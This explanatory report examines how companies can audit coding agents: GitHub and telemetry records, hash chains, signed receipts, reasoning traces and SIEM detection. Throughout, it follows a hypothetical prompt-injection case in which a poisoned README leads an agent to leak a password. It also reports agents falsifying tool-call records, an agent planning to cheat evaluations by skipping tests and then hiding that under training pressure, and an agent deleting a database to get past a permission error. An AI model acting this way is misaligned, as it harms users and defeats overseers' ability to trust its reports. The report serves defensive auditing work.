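GitHub can record pushes, pull requests and merges from every machine, and a developer can't edit its audit log from a laptop. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains the extra fields the log has for agents. `actor_is_agent` marks the actor as an AI agent, `agent_session_id` links the event to a session, and `user` identifies the person who started it. An investigator can use these fields to trace activity under the shared `Copilot` account to a particular session and person. Enterprise account owners can search the last 180 days of Copilot's activity.

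These fields might not help with Ada's change. If Cursor pushes a commit from her laptop with her credentials, GitHub presumably records an ordinary push by Ada. A trailer in the commit message could point to the session, but only if the harness or Ada adds one.

The audit log records actions but leaves out the conversation behind them. In July 2026, GitHub started a public preview that streams Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls to a SIEM system or another collector. The preview covers the cloud agent, the Copilot command line, VS Code, Visual Studio and partner editors such as JetBrains. GitHub can therefore collect sessions from a developer's laptop, but only if the developer uses Copilot.

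The preview opened to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers with enterprise managed users, which are accounts a company creates and controls for its staff. By November 2026 it also covered customers with data residency, who choose the region where GitHub stores their data, according to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*. It was still a preview then, and smaller teams on ordinary plans couldn't use it.

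An enterprise has to turn the streaming on. It can also request sessions from the last 48 hours, but the colleague who found the exception after two weeks would need a stream that was already running. Each streamed record includes the user, the time and the text of a request or response. GitHub cuts records at 1 MB and marks the ones it shortened. Its list of fields for these records doesn't include `agent_session_id`, so an investigator may have to match an audit event to its prompts by user and time.

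Copilot can also export OpenTelemetry data. Identity and several kinds of content have separate settings, all off by default. A company could collect the Copilot account, the local account and the machine name without collecting prompts, which would suit a team that wants to keep sensitive text in a separate store.

### Joining the records of one command

Suppose Ada uses Claude Code for her next change, and the agent runs this command:

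```bash
git commit -m "Add rate limit"
```

A hook records the command and its `tool_use_id`, a unique identifier for that tool call. Claude Code's exported record of the result contains the same identifier, the outcome and the source of the approval. If the company has turned on tool details, the exported record also contains the new commit's identifier. An investigator can match the two records by `tool_use_id`, then use the commit identifier to find the change on GitHub.

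The commit identifier may not appear on the main branch. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into a new one with a different identifier. The investigator then has to use the pull request to find the original commit.

Operating system records are harder to match to an agent's tool calls because they don't normally contain a `tool_use_id`. An investigator can compare the machine, account, time and command text instead, but this is unreliable if two agents run the same command at almost the same moment.

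Claude Code offers a better link between a process and the tool call that started it when its tracing feature is on. It passes each shell command a variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the tool call's place in the trace. Monitoring software that recorded this variable could match the process to the exact call. But Claude Code doesn't pass the variable by default when its model requests go through a company gateway, so a company that uses a gateway with tracing has to turn on another setting.

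| Records to join | Shared identifier |
|---|---|
| Claude Code hook and exported telemetry | `tool_use_id` |
| Claude Code telemetry and GitHub commit | Commit identifier |
| Gateway requests from one session | Session key supplied by the harness |
| Claude Code telemetry and operating-system record | `TRACEPARENT`, if both record it; otherwise machine, account, time and command |
| GitHub audit event and Copilot session | `agent_session_id` |

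For agents on laptops, a company can sensibly start by exporting the harness's telemetry and keeping the EDR software it already has. The telemetry can record what Ada asked for and what the agent tried to do, and the EDR software can record what the agent's commands did on the machine. Cloud agents need a different arrangement because the company often doesn't control the machine they run on.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who can switch it off or avoid it |
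|---|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript and telemetry | Prompts, replies, tool calls, results and approvals, depending on settings | What programs do after a command starts them | The developer, unless administrators lock the settings |
| Hooks | Events that the harness exposes, often before and after an action | Unsupported tools, actions inside scripts, and events during a script failure | Users for their own hooks; local administrators for hooks like Elastic's |
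| Gateway or proxy | Model requests and replies, and remote tool traffic sent through it | Whether a command ran, local tools and direct connections | The gateway's administrator; a developer who uses another route |
| Operating system | Processes, file access and network connections | The reason for an action, unless a tool like AgentSight adds model traffic; work on other machines | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
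| GitHub | Pushes, pull requests and merges; Copilot sessions for eligible customers | Local work by other agents before a push | Enterprise owners; a developer who uses an agent other than Copilot |

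## Can the log itself be trusted?

An auditor who reads in Ada's transcript that the agent read the guidelines, edited `rate_limit.py` and ran the tests still has to decide whether to believe it. That decision depends on four properties, and a log can have one without the others.

| Property | Meaning | How Ada's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody changed the record afterwards | Someone removes the exception from the logged edit |
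| Complete | Every relevant action has a record | The agent uploads a file and the log has no entry for it |
| True | The record matches what happened | The log shows a passing test run that never took place |
| Made by the party it names | The named person or program produced the record | A script adds entries in the harness's name |

### Why an agent's own log is only its report

Ada's agent works under her login, so it can edit its own transcript. Even without a motive to tamper, it could delete a line because of a hidden instruction in a README, or remove the whole folder with a careless cleanup command. An auditor who has only the transcript can't verify what the agent did.

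METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined agent transcripts from a July 2026 incident and found small-scale falsification of tool-call records in about 7% of them (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The US standards institute NIST had raised the problem a few months earlier. In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments on a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which sets no requirements. NIST (2026) lists auditing and non-repudiation (making it hard for a party to deny what it did) among the paper's topics. One question is how organisations can ensure that agents log their actions and intent in "tamper-proof, verifiable ways", according to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future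 of AI security*. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and takes further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Cryptography can reveal that somebody changed a log but can't stop them, so it can't make the log "tamper-proof". Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, calls for "tamper-evident" audit records instead. That seems a more realistic goal.

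### A hash chain on three records

A hash chain protects a log in much the same way that git protects its history, by computing each record's hash from its content and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, applies this formula to every decision about an agent's action.

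Part of Ada's session might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Record | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| r(1) | Read the package's README | h(1) = 5c1e |
| r(2) | Write `rate_limit.py` with the exception | h(2) = a904 |
| r(3) | Run the tests | h(3) = 7be2 |

Suppose someone edits record 2 to hide the exception. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different hash for that record, say 33d0 instead of the logged a904. If the editor also replaces a904 with 33d0 in the log, the mismatch moves to record 3, because its hash, 7be2, depends on a904.

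But the formula contains no secret, so the editor can recompute h(3) as well, and the whole chain is consistent again. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, acknowledges that anyone with enough access to rewrite the entire log can exploit this weakness.

Deleting record 3 is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still match their hashes and nothing in them shows that a third record existed.

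The company can detect both kinds of tampering by giving the latest hash, 7be2, to an outside party when the session ends. The shortened log ends in a904 and the rewritten one in some other value, so neither matches. The outside party needs only the hash, not Ada's code. *aiAuthZ* suggests keeping the hash in storage that blocks overwriting. A second folder on Ada's laptop wouldn't help, because whoever altered the log could alter that too. Records made after the last stored hash remain unprotected, so a company that stores one every hour could lose up to an hour of evidence.

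*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete personal data without removing a record from the middle of the chain, which would break it. The system computes the chain from hashes of the sensitive content, so the chain still passes the check if the company erases an old prompt and keeps its hash. The system also adds a record of the erasure.

Chaining takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library for audit records, handled about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. This was 93 times slower than adding entries to a list in memory, but still fast enough to chain Elastic's 13 million events in about five minutes.

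### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an inefficient way to prove that one record belongs to a large log. If Elastic had chained its 13 million events, an auditor checking one record would need every later record to recompute the hashes up to the end.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, the tree has a single top hash, called the root:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

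To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the company supplies the record and two hashes, d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor hashes record 3 to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and checks that the answer matches the root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Proving that one record is in a log of 13 million takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor doesn't need to see the other records, which matters if the log contains colleagues' prompts.

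The auditor must already have the root from a source they trust. The proof also can't show whether the agent took actions that were never recorded in the tree.

### Signatures and transparency logs

A hash can show that content changed, but not who produced it. A signature links a log or a commit to its signer, who uses a private key to compute a value from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value.

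Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows that a given signer produced an unaltered payload, but not that the payload is complete or true. If the harness records that the tests passed when they failed, the signature on that record will still be valid. A signature also can't stop somebody from deleting the whole signed file.

An agent that can use the signing key can produce a valid signature on an invented log, just as it can on a commit. Kainan and Hershman therefore want both the key and the log store kept out of reach of the agent's tools.

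A transparency log is an append-only Merkle tree that outsiders can check. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' actions, points to Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log's operator can prove that an entry is in the log and that today's log still contains every entry from yesterday's. A dishonest operator could still show one history to Ada's company and another to its auditor. Independent witnesses make this much harder by signing each root hash, so that the company and the auditor can check that they have the same one.

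With these methods, an auditor can verify that a log is intact and that no record already committed to it is missing, but can't detect an action that nobody recorded. The hashes and signatures are the same whether or not that action took place. *Mandato*, which combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and outside timestamps, therefore claims too much when it concludes that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator".

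Zhao cites a test in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, and the chain's result is unsurprising because a chain can't detect an entry that was already false when it was added. But the test is still a good reason not to assume that a hash-chained log is complete.

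### What two recent systems add

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines several of these methods. It chains every event, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and links each batch's root to the previous one. It then posts the result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Its developers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions and measured how often each layer caught the change.

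| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, as in Ada's example. The perfect score for Merkle batches probably overstates how well they work. The 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches of 100, so even the last event had a finished tree. In a running system, up to 99 recent events wouldn't have one yet. An intruder who controlled the machine might also rewrite the local trees, and the developers accept that detecting a missing ending after a break-in requires a copy elsewhere.

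The paper describes the system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but these look like totals, because plain logging took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test. The system would then add closer to 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, which is negligible compared with a test run. Posting to the blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, assuming particular fees and batches of 100.

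Ada's company probably doesn't need a blockchain. The developers themselves think a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. A blockchain becomes useful when two organisations are in a dispute and never agreed on an outside party to hold the hashes.

The developers list six limits:

- The recorder misses actions that bypass it.
- Nobody can trust entries written after an intruder takes over the machine.
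- If the company loses the stored content, the hash proves only that a record existed.
- Agents can communicate through channels the recorder doesn't cover.
- The blockchain may be unavailable.
- The operator may delay posting to it.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) treats a whole session as the unit of evidence. It packs the session's model calls, tool calls, software versions and other records into a "Run Capsule". It then signs the capsule, gets a timestamp from an outside authority and enters the capsule in a Merkle log whose roots independent witnesses also sign. Without the outside timestamp, a signer could set a clock back and claim that a log was older than it is.

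The capsule also contains a signed record of the secrets that a scanner removed, so an auditor can see that a password was there without learning it. The record doesn't prove that the scanner found every secret.

In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, verification rejected all three types of tampering. NovaFabric captured every model call and MCP tool call he expected, but its completeness score averaged 0.652 across ten scenarios because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of events. In a trial with 314 machines, the service that receives capsules lost none but handled at most 61.6 requests a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took about 27 seconds or longer. These delays wouldn't hold up Ada's agent, because signing and uploading happen separately, but evidence could arrive late during a busy period.

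NovaFabric also drops or summarises events if its local queue fills up, since its designer didn't want logging to stop an agent's work. Elastic made a similar choice with its hooks. This is reasonable for a development team, but an attacker could try to flood the queue before doing something harmful.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that an auditor has to trust, among other things, the software that captures events, the queue and whoever holds the signing key. A key holder can sign a false capsule, and no later check will detect it. He calls the software experimental, and no independent party has yet tried the procedure meant to let outsiders verify a capsule with ordinary tools.

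### Receipts from the receiving service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls keep the record of each interaction. The service signs a receipt for what it received and did. Neither the agent nor the company running it has the service's key, so neither can forge the receipt.

His protocol, Sello, works like this:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
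2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the outcome, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. The owner later finds the receipt using a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts it.

If GitHub used Sello, Ada's company could get a signed receipt for her agent's push even if someone had wiped her laptop. An MCP server on that laptop could also issue receipts, but they would be much weaker evidence because the agent might be able to access the server's key.

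Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on Figuera's laptop, and checking one took 0.28. These times exclude the network delay of publishing to a public log, although a service could publish after replying to the agent. The signed receipt is 467 bytes long, regardless of the size of the request.

The bigger problem is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services have little reason to issue receipts that mainly benefit somebody else's auditor. A service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. A log operator could return only ten of the owner's twenty receipts, all valid, with no sign that the other ten were missing.

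Receipts also don't cover a coding agent's local edits. Editing `rate_limit.py` on Ada's laptop doesn't involve an outside service, so it produces no receipt. Receipts could cover the push and the package download, but they couldn't show how the exception got into the file.

### Comparing two records of the same action

A company can get some of the benefit now by comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent can't write. Zhao recommends doing this in both directions. For Ada's pushes, an auditor would check each push in the session logs against GitHub's records to confirm that it happened, then search GitHub's records for pushes that the session logs left out.

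Zhao illustrates this with an invented case in which an agent sends emails for a firm. The agent's signed and chained log passes every check and records three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four. Either the log is incomplete or someone else sent the fourth email. The auditor can't tell which, because a person could have used the same account.

Ada's company would have the same problem. She and her agent share credentials, so a push that is missing from the session log may be hers. If the agent had its own credentials, comparing pushes with the log would be far more useful, because every push made with those credentials should have a matching session.

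The two records also have to come from independent sources. A Claude Code hook and Claude Code's exported telemetry can share a `tool_use_id`, but both depend on the same harness. If the harness reports the wrong command, both may contain the same error. Process records from EDR software are a better check on commands, as is GitHub's audit log on pushes.

The records also need enough detail to reveal a mismatch. If both contain only "git push", they match even if the agent reported pushing to a test branch but pushed to `main`. Zhao finds this weakness in the IETF draft, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient.

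Even a careful comparison is better at disproving a claim than confirming it. Suppose the company says its agents never push to `main` without approval. One reliable record of a push to `main`, together with a complete approval log that has no matching entry, disproves this. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs evidence that covers every possible push. Zhao's short proof is that if an unapproved push could have happened without changing any of the records the auditor sees, those records can't rule it out, however well the company has signed them.

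It helps to send important actions through a system the agent can't avoid. If GitHub accepts changes to `main` only through pull requests, and nobody can bypass that rule, its records can cover every change to the branch. A company has no comparable record of the files an agent reads on a laptop unless it also monitors the operating system. Ada's company could therefore be fairly sure what reached `main` but not whether the agent ever read the poisoned README.

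## Does the agent's recorded reasoning explain its actions?

Suppose Ada's company did monitor her laptop and could show that the agent opened the poisoned README before it wrote the exception into `rate_limit.py`. It still wouldn't know whether the README was the reason. Many models produce text about a task before they act on it, and a log of that text looks like the obvious place to find out. The case for keeping it has three premises:

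1. The reasoning trace states the agent's grounds for an action.
2. Those grounds produced the action.
3. The log preserves the trace.

If all of them are true, an investigator can read why the agent did something. In *The Reasoning Revolution*, Seifried (2025), an executive at the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, uses an incident of his own to argue that this already works. Someone asked him why he had created an entry in a shared Airtable database two months earlier, and he couldn't remember. The entry came from an access token he had set up for AI tools, so he searched his AI conversation logs and found both his request and Claude's reasoning. He had asked for a new project in "CINO Research", and Claude had chosen a database called Research Initiative Tracker because it looked like the right one.

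Seifried says the work took 15 minutes instead of hours. But his prompt and the record of what Claude created would already have explained most of what happened. The recorded reasoning added Claude's stated reason for picking that database, and Seifried doesn't describe checking whether it was the real one.

Coder claims that recorded reasoning helps an auditor tell a person's instruction from a model's misunderstanding. Coder also mentions an agent that deletes and recreates a database because it lacks permission to run the query somebody asked for. Either the reasoning or the "permission denied" error might well explain that deletion, but Coder discards tool results, including the error.

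### What customers receive

For most commercial models, the log can't include a readable copy of the full trace because the customer never receives one. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that no display setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but on newer Claude models the text field is empty by default. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness sends back with its next request so that the model can continue where it left off.

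On Ada's model, Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning is off unless the harness turns it on, and its text stays hidden unless the harness also requests a summary. So if her log contains no reasoning, the model may have produced none, or Cursor may not have requested a summary. An auditor with the complete response could tell which, because hidden reasoning still leaves an encrypted block. The blogger McCanna opened Claude Code's session files to read the reasoning and found a 600-character signature with no text.

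OpenAI doesn't return raw reasoning from its hosted models either. It provides a summary on request, though some customers must verify their organisation first. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the company's API returns only the final output by default, but customers can turn on summaries.

| Models | Reasoning returned by default | What a customer can turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Claude models | An empty text field and an encrypted copy | A summary |
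| OpenAI's hosted models | No readable text | A summary, on models that support it |
| Gemini | None | A summary |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Raw reasoning | – |

OpenAI publishes the weights of its gpt-oss models, so a company can run them on its own machines and record their raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes this text as meant for analysis and safety research, and advises against showing it to end users. A company that insists on full traces could use one of these models, but its agent would probably be weaker.

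Anthropic used to return more of Claude's reasoning, in full for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and as a summary for the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic encrypts the reasoning to guard against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. Its *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract Claude's reasoning in particular. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in an ordinary reply isn't a reliable workaround, because several newer models may refuse.

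The harness can leave out more of the reasoning. None of the five event types that Niemi lists in Claude Code's telemetry contains reasoning. A hook or gateway can't recover text that the provider never sent, so Coder stores at best a summary of the reasoning from current Claude and OpenAI models. The model's developer would have to supply the full traces that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to see.

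Some newer Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, addressed to the person watching. When summaries are on, these updates arrive in the same format as reasoning, and Anthropic says nothing distinguishes the two. An auditor could therefore mistake one of these updates for the model's reasoning.

### What a trace can leave out

Even a complete trace may omit the agent's actual reasons. Researchers call a trace faithful if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. To measure this with an influence they control, they can ask a model the same question with and without a planted hint. They then count how many traces mention the hint in the cases where it changed the answer.

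Researchers have known about such omissions for several years. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of unfaithful explanations and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found the problem in reasoning models too. A rate from a planted-hint test is hard to apply to Ada's session because it may depend on the model and the kind of influence. In a real incident, nobody knows the true influence beforehand, so nobody can count what the trace left out.

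A small result from Yun and colleagues is closer to Ada's case. They asked agents in a simulated bank to list the inputs behind each action. An attacker's text reached the agent in 54 runs, and in four of these the researchers could link an unauthorised action to an earlier input. In all four, the agent's list for the first such action omitted the input that carried the attack, although in two of the runs the agent had cited it earlier. All four runs used one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on one task with its reasoning turned off, so they don't give a general rate. Still, they show that an agent's list of inputs can omit the one an investigator needs.

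Training can also make traces less informative. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Baker and colleagues found an OpenAI agent's trace that openly contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. Baker and colleagues also found that strong training pressure on the trace, such as penalising a model for reasoning about such cheating, can lead the model to hide the behaviour. Ada's company can't easily find out how a developer trained its model, so it can't tell how far to trust a trace that shows no sign of cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

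### Right answers without evidence

Someone also has to interpret the trace or explanation, and companies increasingly give that job to another model. Yun and colleagues' main experiments test how well this works, using explanations that agents wrote on request rather than reasoning traces. Two of the three agent models ran with reasoning off, and the third ran with it set to low.

The agents carried out banking tasks such as paying a bill, and attackers could add text to one document or transaction description. Before each tool call, the agent had to write a paragraph about the action, a note, and a list of the inputs it relied on. This produced 694 completed episodes, and Yun and colleagues made three views of each log:

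| View | Contents |
|---|---|
| L0 | Tool calls and their results |
| L1 | The same, plus the agent's paragraph |
| L2 | The same, plus details of the inputs, the agent's note and list, and automatic checks |

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each view and tried to name the source of the action. Adding the agent's paragraph gave it 13.9% more text to process but left its answer unchanged in 642 of 694 episodes.

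The paragraph often made a difference when there was a source to discuss. Of the identical answers, 607 were "none" both times. In the other 87 episodes, the reader named a source in at least one of the two views, and its answer changed in 52. Yun and colleagues present these figures as a measure of how stable the answers were, and don't say whether the changes were improvements.

L0 also differs from a log of agents working normally, because every agent had to write explanations, which Yun and colleagues removed afterwards. Writing them may have changed what the agents did, so the comparison can't show what a company would gain by asking its agents for explanations.

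The later experiments measured correctness directly, on 64 cases. In one case, an agent reads a bill, sends a payment to the account number on it, and cites its source as `in-3`. The reader has to work out which record the agent cited. The log supports answering "the bill" only if it includes a table linking `in-3` to the bill. Without the table, the reader should decline to answer, even though the bill is a sensible guess because it contains the account number.

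In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on this table. Luna and a second reader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did as follows on those 28:

| Reader | Table | Correctly declined | Correct and supported | Unsupported answer | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

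The cases in the last column are a subset of those in the column before it. Across all 64 cases without the table, Sonnet gave 46 correct answers, 22 of which had no support in the evidence it received. Luna gave 43 correct answers, 12 of them unsupported. Scoring these readers only on correct answers would have made them seem far more reliable than they were.

Trusting the readers when they agree doesn't solve this, because both gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Yun and colleagues also replaced labels like `in-3` with random ones, in case the readers were guessing from the numbers. Luna's unsupported answers fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

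Including the table helped much more, although each reader still made 12 to 16 errors over the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made none. For Ada's company, this suggests giving every file the agent reads an identifier, recording which file each identifier refers to, and checking the agent's citations with ordinary code. The sample comes from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, so the exact rates may not carry over to coding.

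Even a fully supported citation shows only that the agent named a record. Yun and colleagues state that such a citation doesn't establish whether the agent relied on the record.

### Why replay doesn't settle it

An investigator could try to find the cause by rerunning the session with the poisoned README and again with a clean one. If the agent writes the exception only when the README is poisoned, the README seems to be the cause.

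But the same prompt can lead to different actions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different choice early in a session can send the agent to another file, and everything after that may change. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this randomness. Yun and colleagues did this and fixed the random seed where they could, but they warn that hosted models may still vary. Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default on Opus 4.8 and newer Claude models, so an investigator can't set it to zero for them.

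One rerun is therefore weak evidence. Yun and colleagues reran one incident twice unchanged and twice with the suspected source removed. The unauthorised action didn't happen in any of the four runs, so they couldn't tell whether removing the source had any effect. This isn't surprising if attacks succeed only occasionally, and their most successful attack text worked in 3 of 18 runs. At that rate, the attack would fail in both of two reruns about 69% of the time, and an investigator would need 17 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

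Changing one file in the middle of a session is getting harder too. The investigator may want to keep everything up to the point where the agent read the README, including its earlier reasoning, and see what it does next with a clean copy. That works if no reasoning came after the README. If some did, newer models may no longer accept it. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI removes reasoning that follows an edited message, and it gives a rewritten tool result as an example. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic returns an error unless the developer agrees to drop the affected reasoning. The same applies to four other recent models for accounts created since 31 August 2026. Ada's Opus 4.8 isn't one of the models Anthropic lists. Both companies do this to prevent distillation, but it means the rerun differs from the original in the missing reasoning as well as the README.

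The investigator can avoid this problem by rerunning the session from Ada's first prompt many times with each version of the README. If the exception appeared in 15 of 20 runs with the poisoned file and in none of 20 with the clean one, that would be good evidence that the hidden instruction can cause it. It would still not prove that the instruction caused the exception in the session that produced Ada's commit, because the reruns only measure what the agent tends to do.

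### What a trace is good for

Elastic's view that incident responders mainly need to know what the agent did is probably right for the first hours, when the team has to contain the damage. Coder's decision to keep records of the agent's reasoning makes more sense afterwards, when somebody has to prevent a repeat.

If Ada's company can't store both the reasoning and the tool results, it should store the results, because auditors can use them to check what the model wrote. Keeping both is better, and a summary of the reasoning adds little to the bill, since Anthropic charges for the full reasoning even when it returns no text.

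What an investigator can infer depends on what the trace contains:

| In the trace | Reasonable inference | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The header name from the README, before the edit | The model had probably read the hidden instruction | Whether the instruction caused the edit |
| A plan to skip a failing test, followed by a command that skips it | The skip was probably no accident | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
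| A statement that Ada asked for the exception | The investigator should check her prompt | Whether the model misread her or made it up |
| No mention of the README | Very little, especially from a summary | Whether the README influenced the edit |

The header name is the most useful entry in the trace for Ada's company, because the investigator can use it to identify the file to look for. If the README's old version contains the instruction, Ada's prompt doesn't, and repeated runs produce the exception only with the poisoned file, prompt injection becomes the most likely explanation. The investigator could reach that conclusion without the trace, but would have to work out which of the files the agent read was poisoned.

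## Why do SIEM tools miss anomalous agent behaviour?

The investigator in Ada's case had a lead because a colleague had noticed the exception in `rate_limit.py`. Companies usually rely on SIEM software to detect trouble, but it can collect many records of an agent's actions without raising an alert.

Imagine that a different poisoned README leads Ada's agent through four steps:

1. At 09:02, the agent reads the README, which tells it to check the project's settings and install a small helper package.
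2. At 09:03, it opens `.env`, which contains a database password.
3. At 09:04, it installs the package, whose install script sends the password to the attacker.
4. At 14:30, after Ada has come back from a long meeting and approved the change, it pushes a commit that adds the package to the project.

### How a SIEM reaches an alert

The first stage is collection. Suppose Ada's company sends its SIEM system EDR records from laptops and GitHub's audit log. The EDR software reports that a package manager started and opened network connections, but it may not report every file a program reads, because programs read so many. The SIEM system may therefore have no record that the README and `.env` were read.

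The next stage is normalisation, which translates records from different sources into common fields. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists normalisation among the challenges of running these systems, along with gaps in collection. If the EDR software records Ada as `ada` and GitHub records her as `ada-myorg`, the SIEM system needs a table that links the two names. Otherwise the installation and the push seem to come from two people. Elastic had a similar problem with its first hook logs, which stored the same command under different field names depending on the type of event.

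The SIEM tool then searches the data using rules. Microsoft says the most common kind of rule in Sentinel, its SIEM product, runs a saved search at regular intervals over a fixed stretch of recent data, called the lookback period. If the number of results passes a threshold, the rule raises an alert. *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale* (Kale, 2026) proposes several thresholds for agents, such as more than 100 requests a minute from one account for over 30 seconds, or more than three services contacted within a minute. Ada's agent stays well below both of these limits.

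A rule can also correlate events, meaning it looks for a combination such as a package installation and a push by the same person. But according to Microsoft's *Create a scheduled analytics rule from scratch*, a Sentinel rule evaluates only records from within its lookback period. With a one-hour period, no search would include both the installation at 09:04 and the push at 14:30.

Sentinel can also compare each user or machine with its own history, its peers and the whole organisation. Microsoft says it considers details such as the type of action, the location and the device, and scores each activity from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most abnormal. Ada pushes commits from the same laptop every day, and her colleagues install packages all the time, so both the push and the install would probably score low.

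Opening `.env` wouldn't stand out either, even if the company recorded it, because Ada's agent did so only once and inside the project. Elastic suggests that twenty reads of credential files in an hour from outside the project would be worth investigating on a machine that normally has about four a day.

An alert could still fire, for example if somebody had already reported the package or the attacker's server as malicious. If both were new, the company might get no warning.

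### Two actors on one account

The agent uses Ada's account and runs under a program she started, so an analyst who saw all four steps would naturally attribute them to her. The steps also look like a normal day's work for a developer.

Many companies struggle to tell agent activity from human activity, though people often exaggerate the best-known figure for this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations "can't clearly distinguish" the two. Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), which gives the full survey results, shows that 32% could tell them apart "very clearly". The 68% are everyone else, which could include people who can usually tell. Kale exaggerates the finding, writing that the 68% "cannot distinguish" the two at all.

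The respondents were more confident about tracing. In Baron's report, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. Both answers can be true, because a company may be able to trace an action once it knows an agent was involved, but unable to tell the agent's actions from a developer's.

The survey collected 228 responses from IT and security staff in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Half of the organisations used coding agents, but the questions covered agents of every kind. In 31% of organisations, agents worked under a person's identity, as Ada's agent does, and in 43% they worked under shared accounts.

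Two other surveys by the alliance also suggest that companies have limited visibility into their agents. In one, which the identity company Strata Identity commissioned, 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The other found unknown agents in 82% of enterprises. Surveys like these measure what staff know or believe, which may differ from what their companies' logs could show.

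### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, ask a simpler question: can software tell that an agent is running at all? Shadow AI is AI that employees use without their company's approval. The paper describes everything a monitoring tool can observe about a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is a program's behaviour, such as which processes it starts and when it opens connections, and ι is its identity, which covers the names of the software and the services it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same β but a different ι.

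For example, a script might send requests to Anthropic's servers and pass commands to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. An otherwise identical script might contact a package index instead, with the same connection pattern. A detector that uses only β has to treat the two alike, so it either flags both and raises a false alarm or flags neither and misses the agent.

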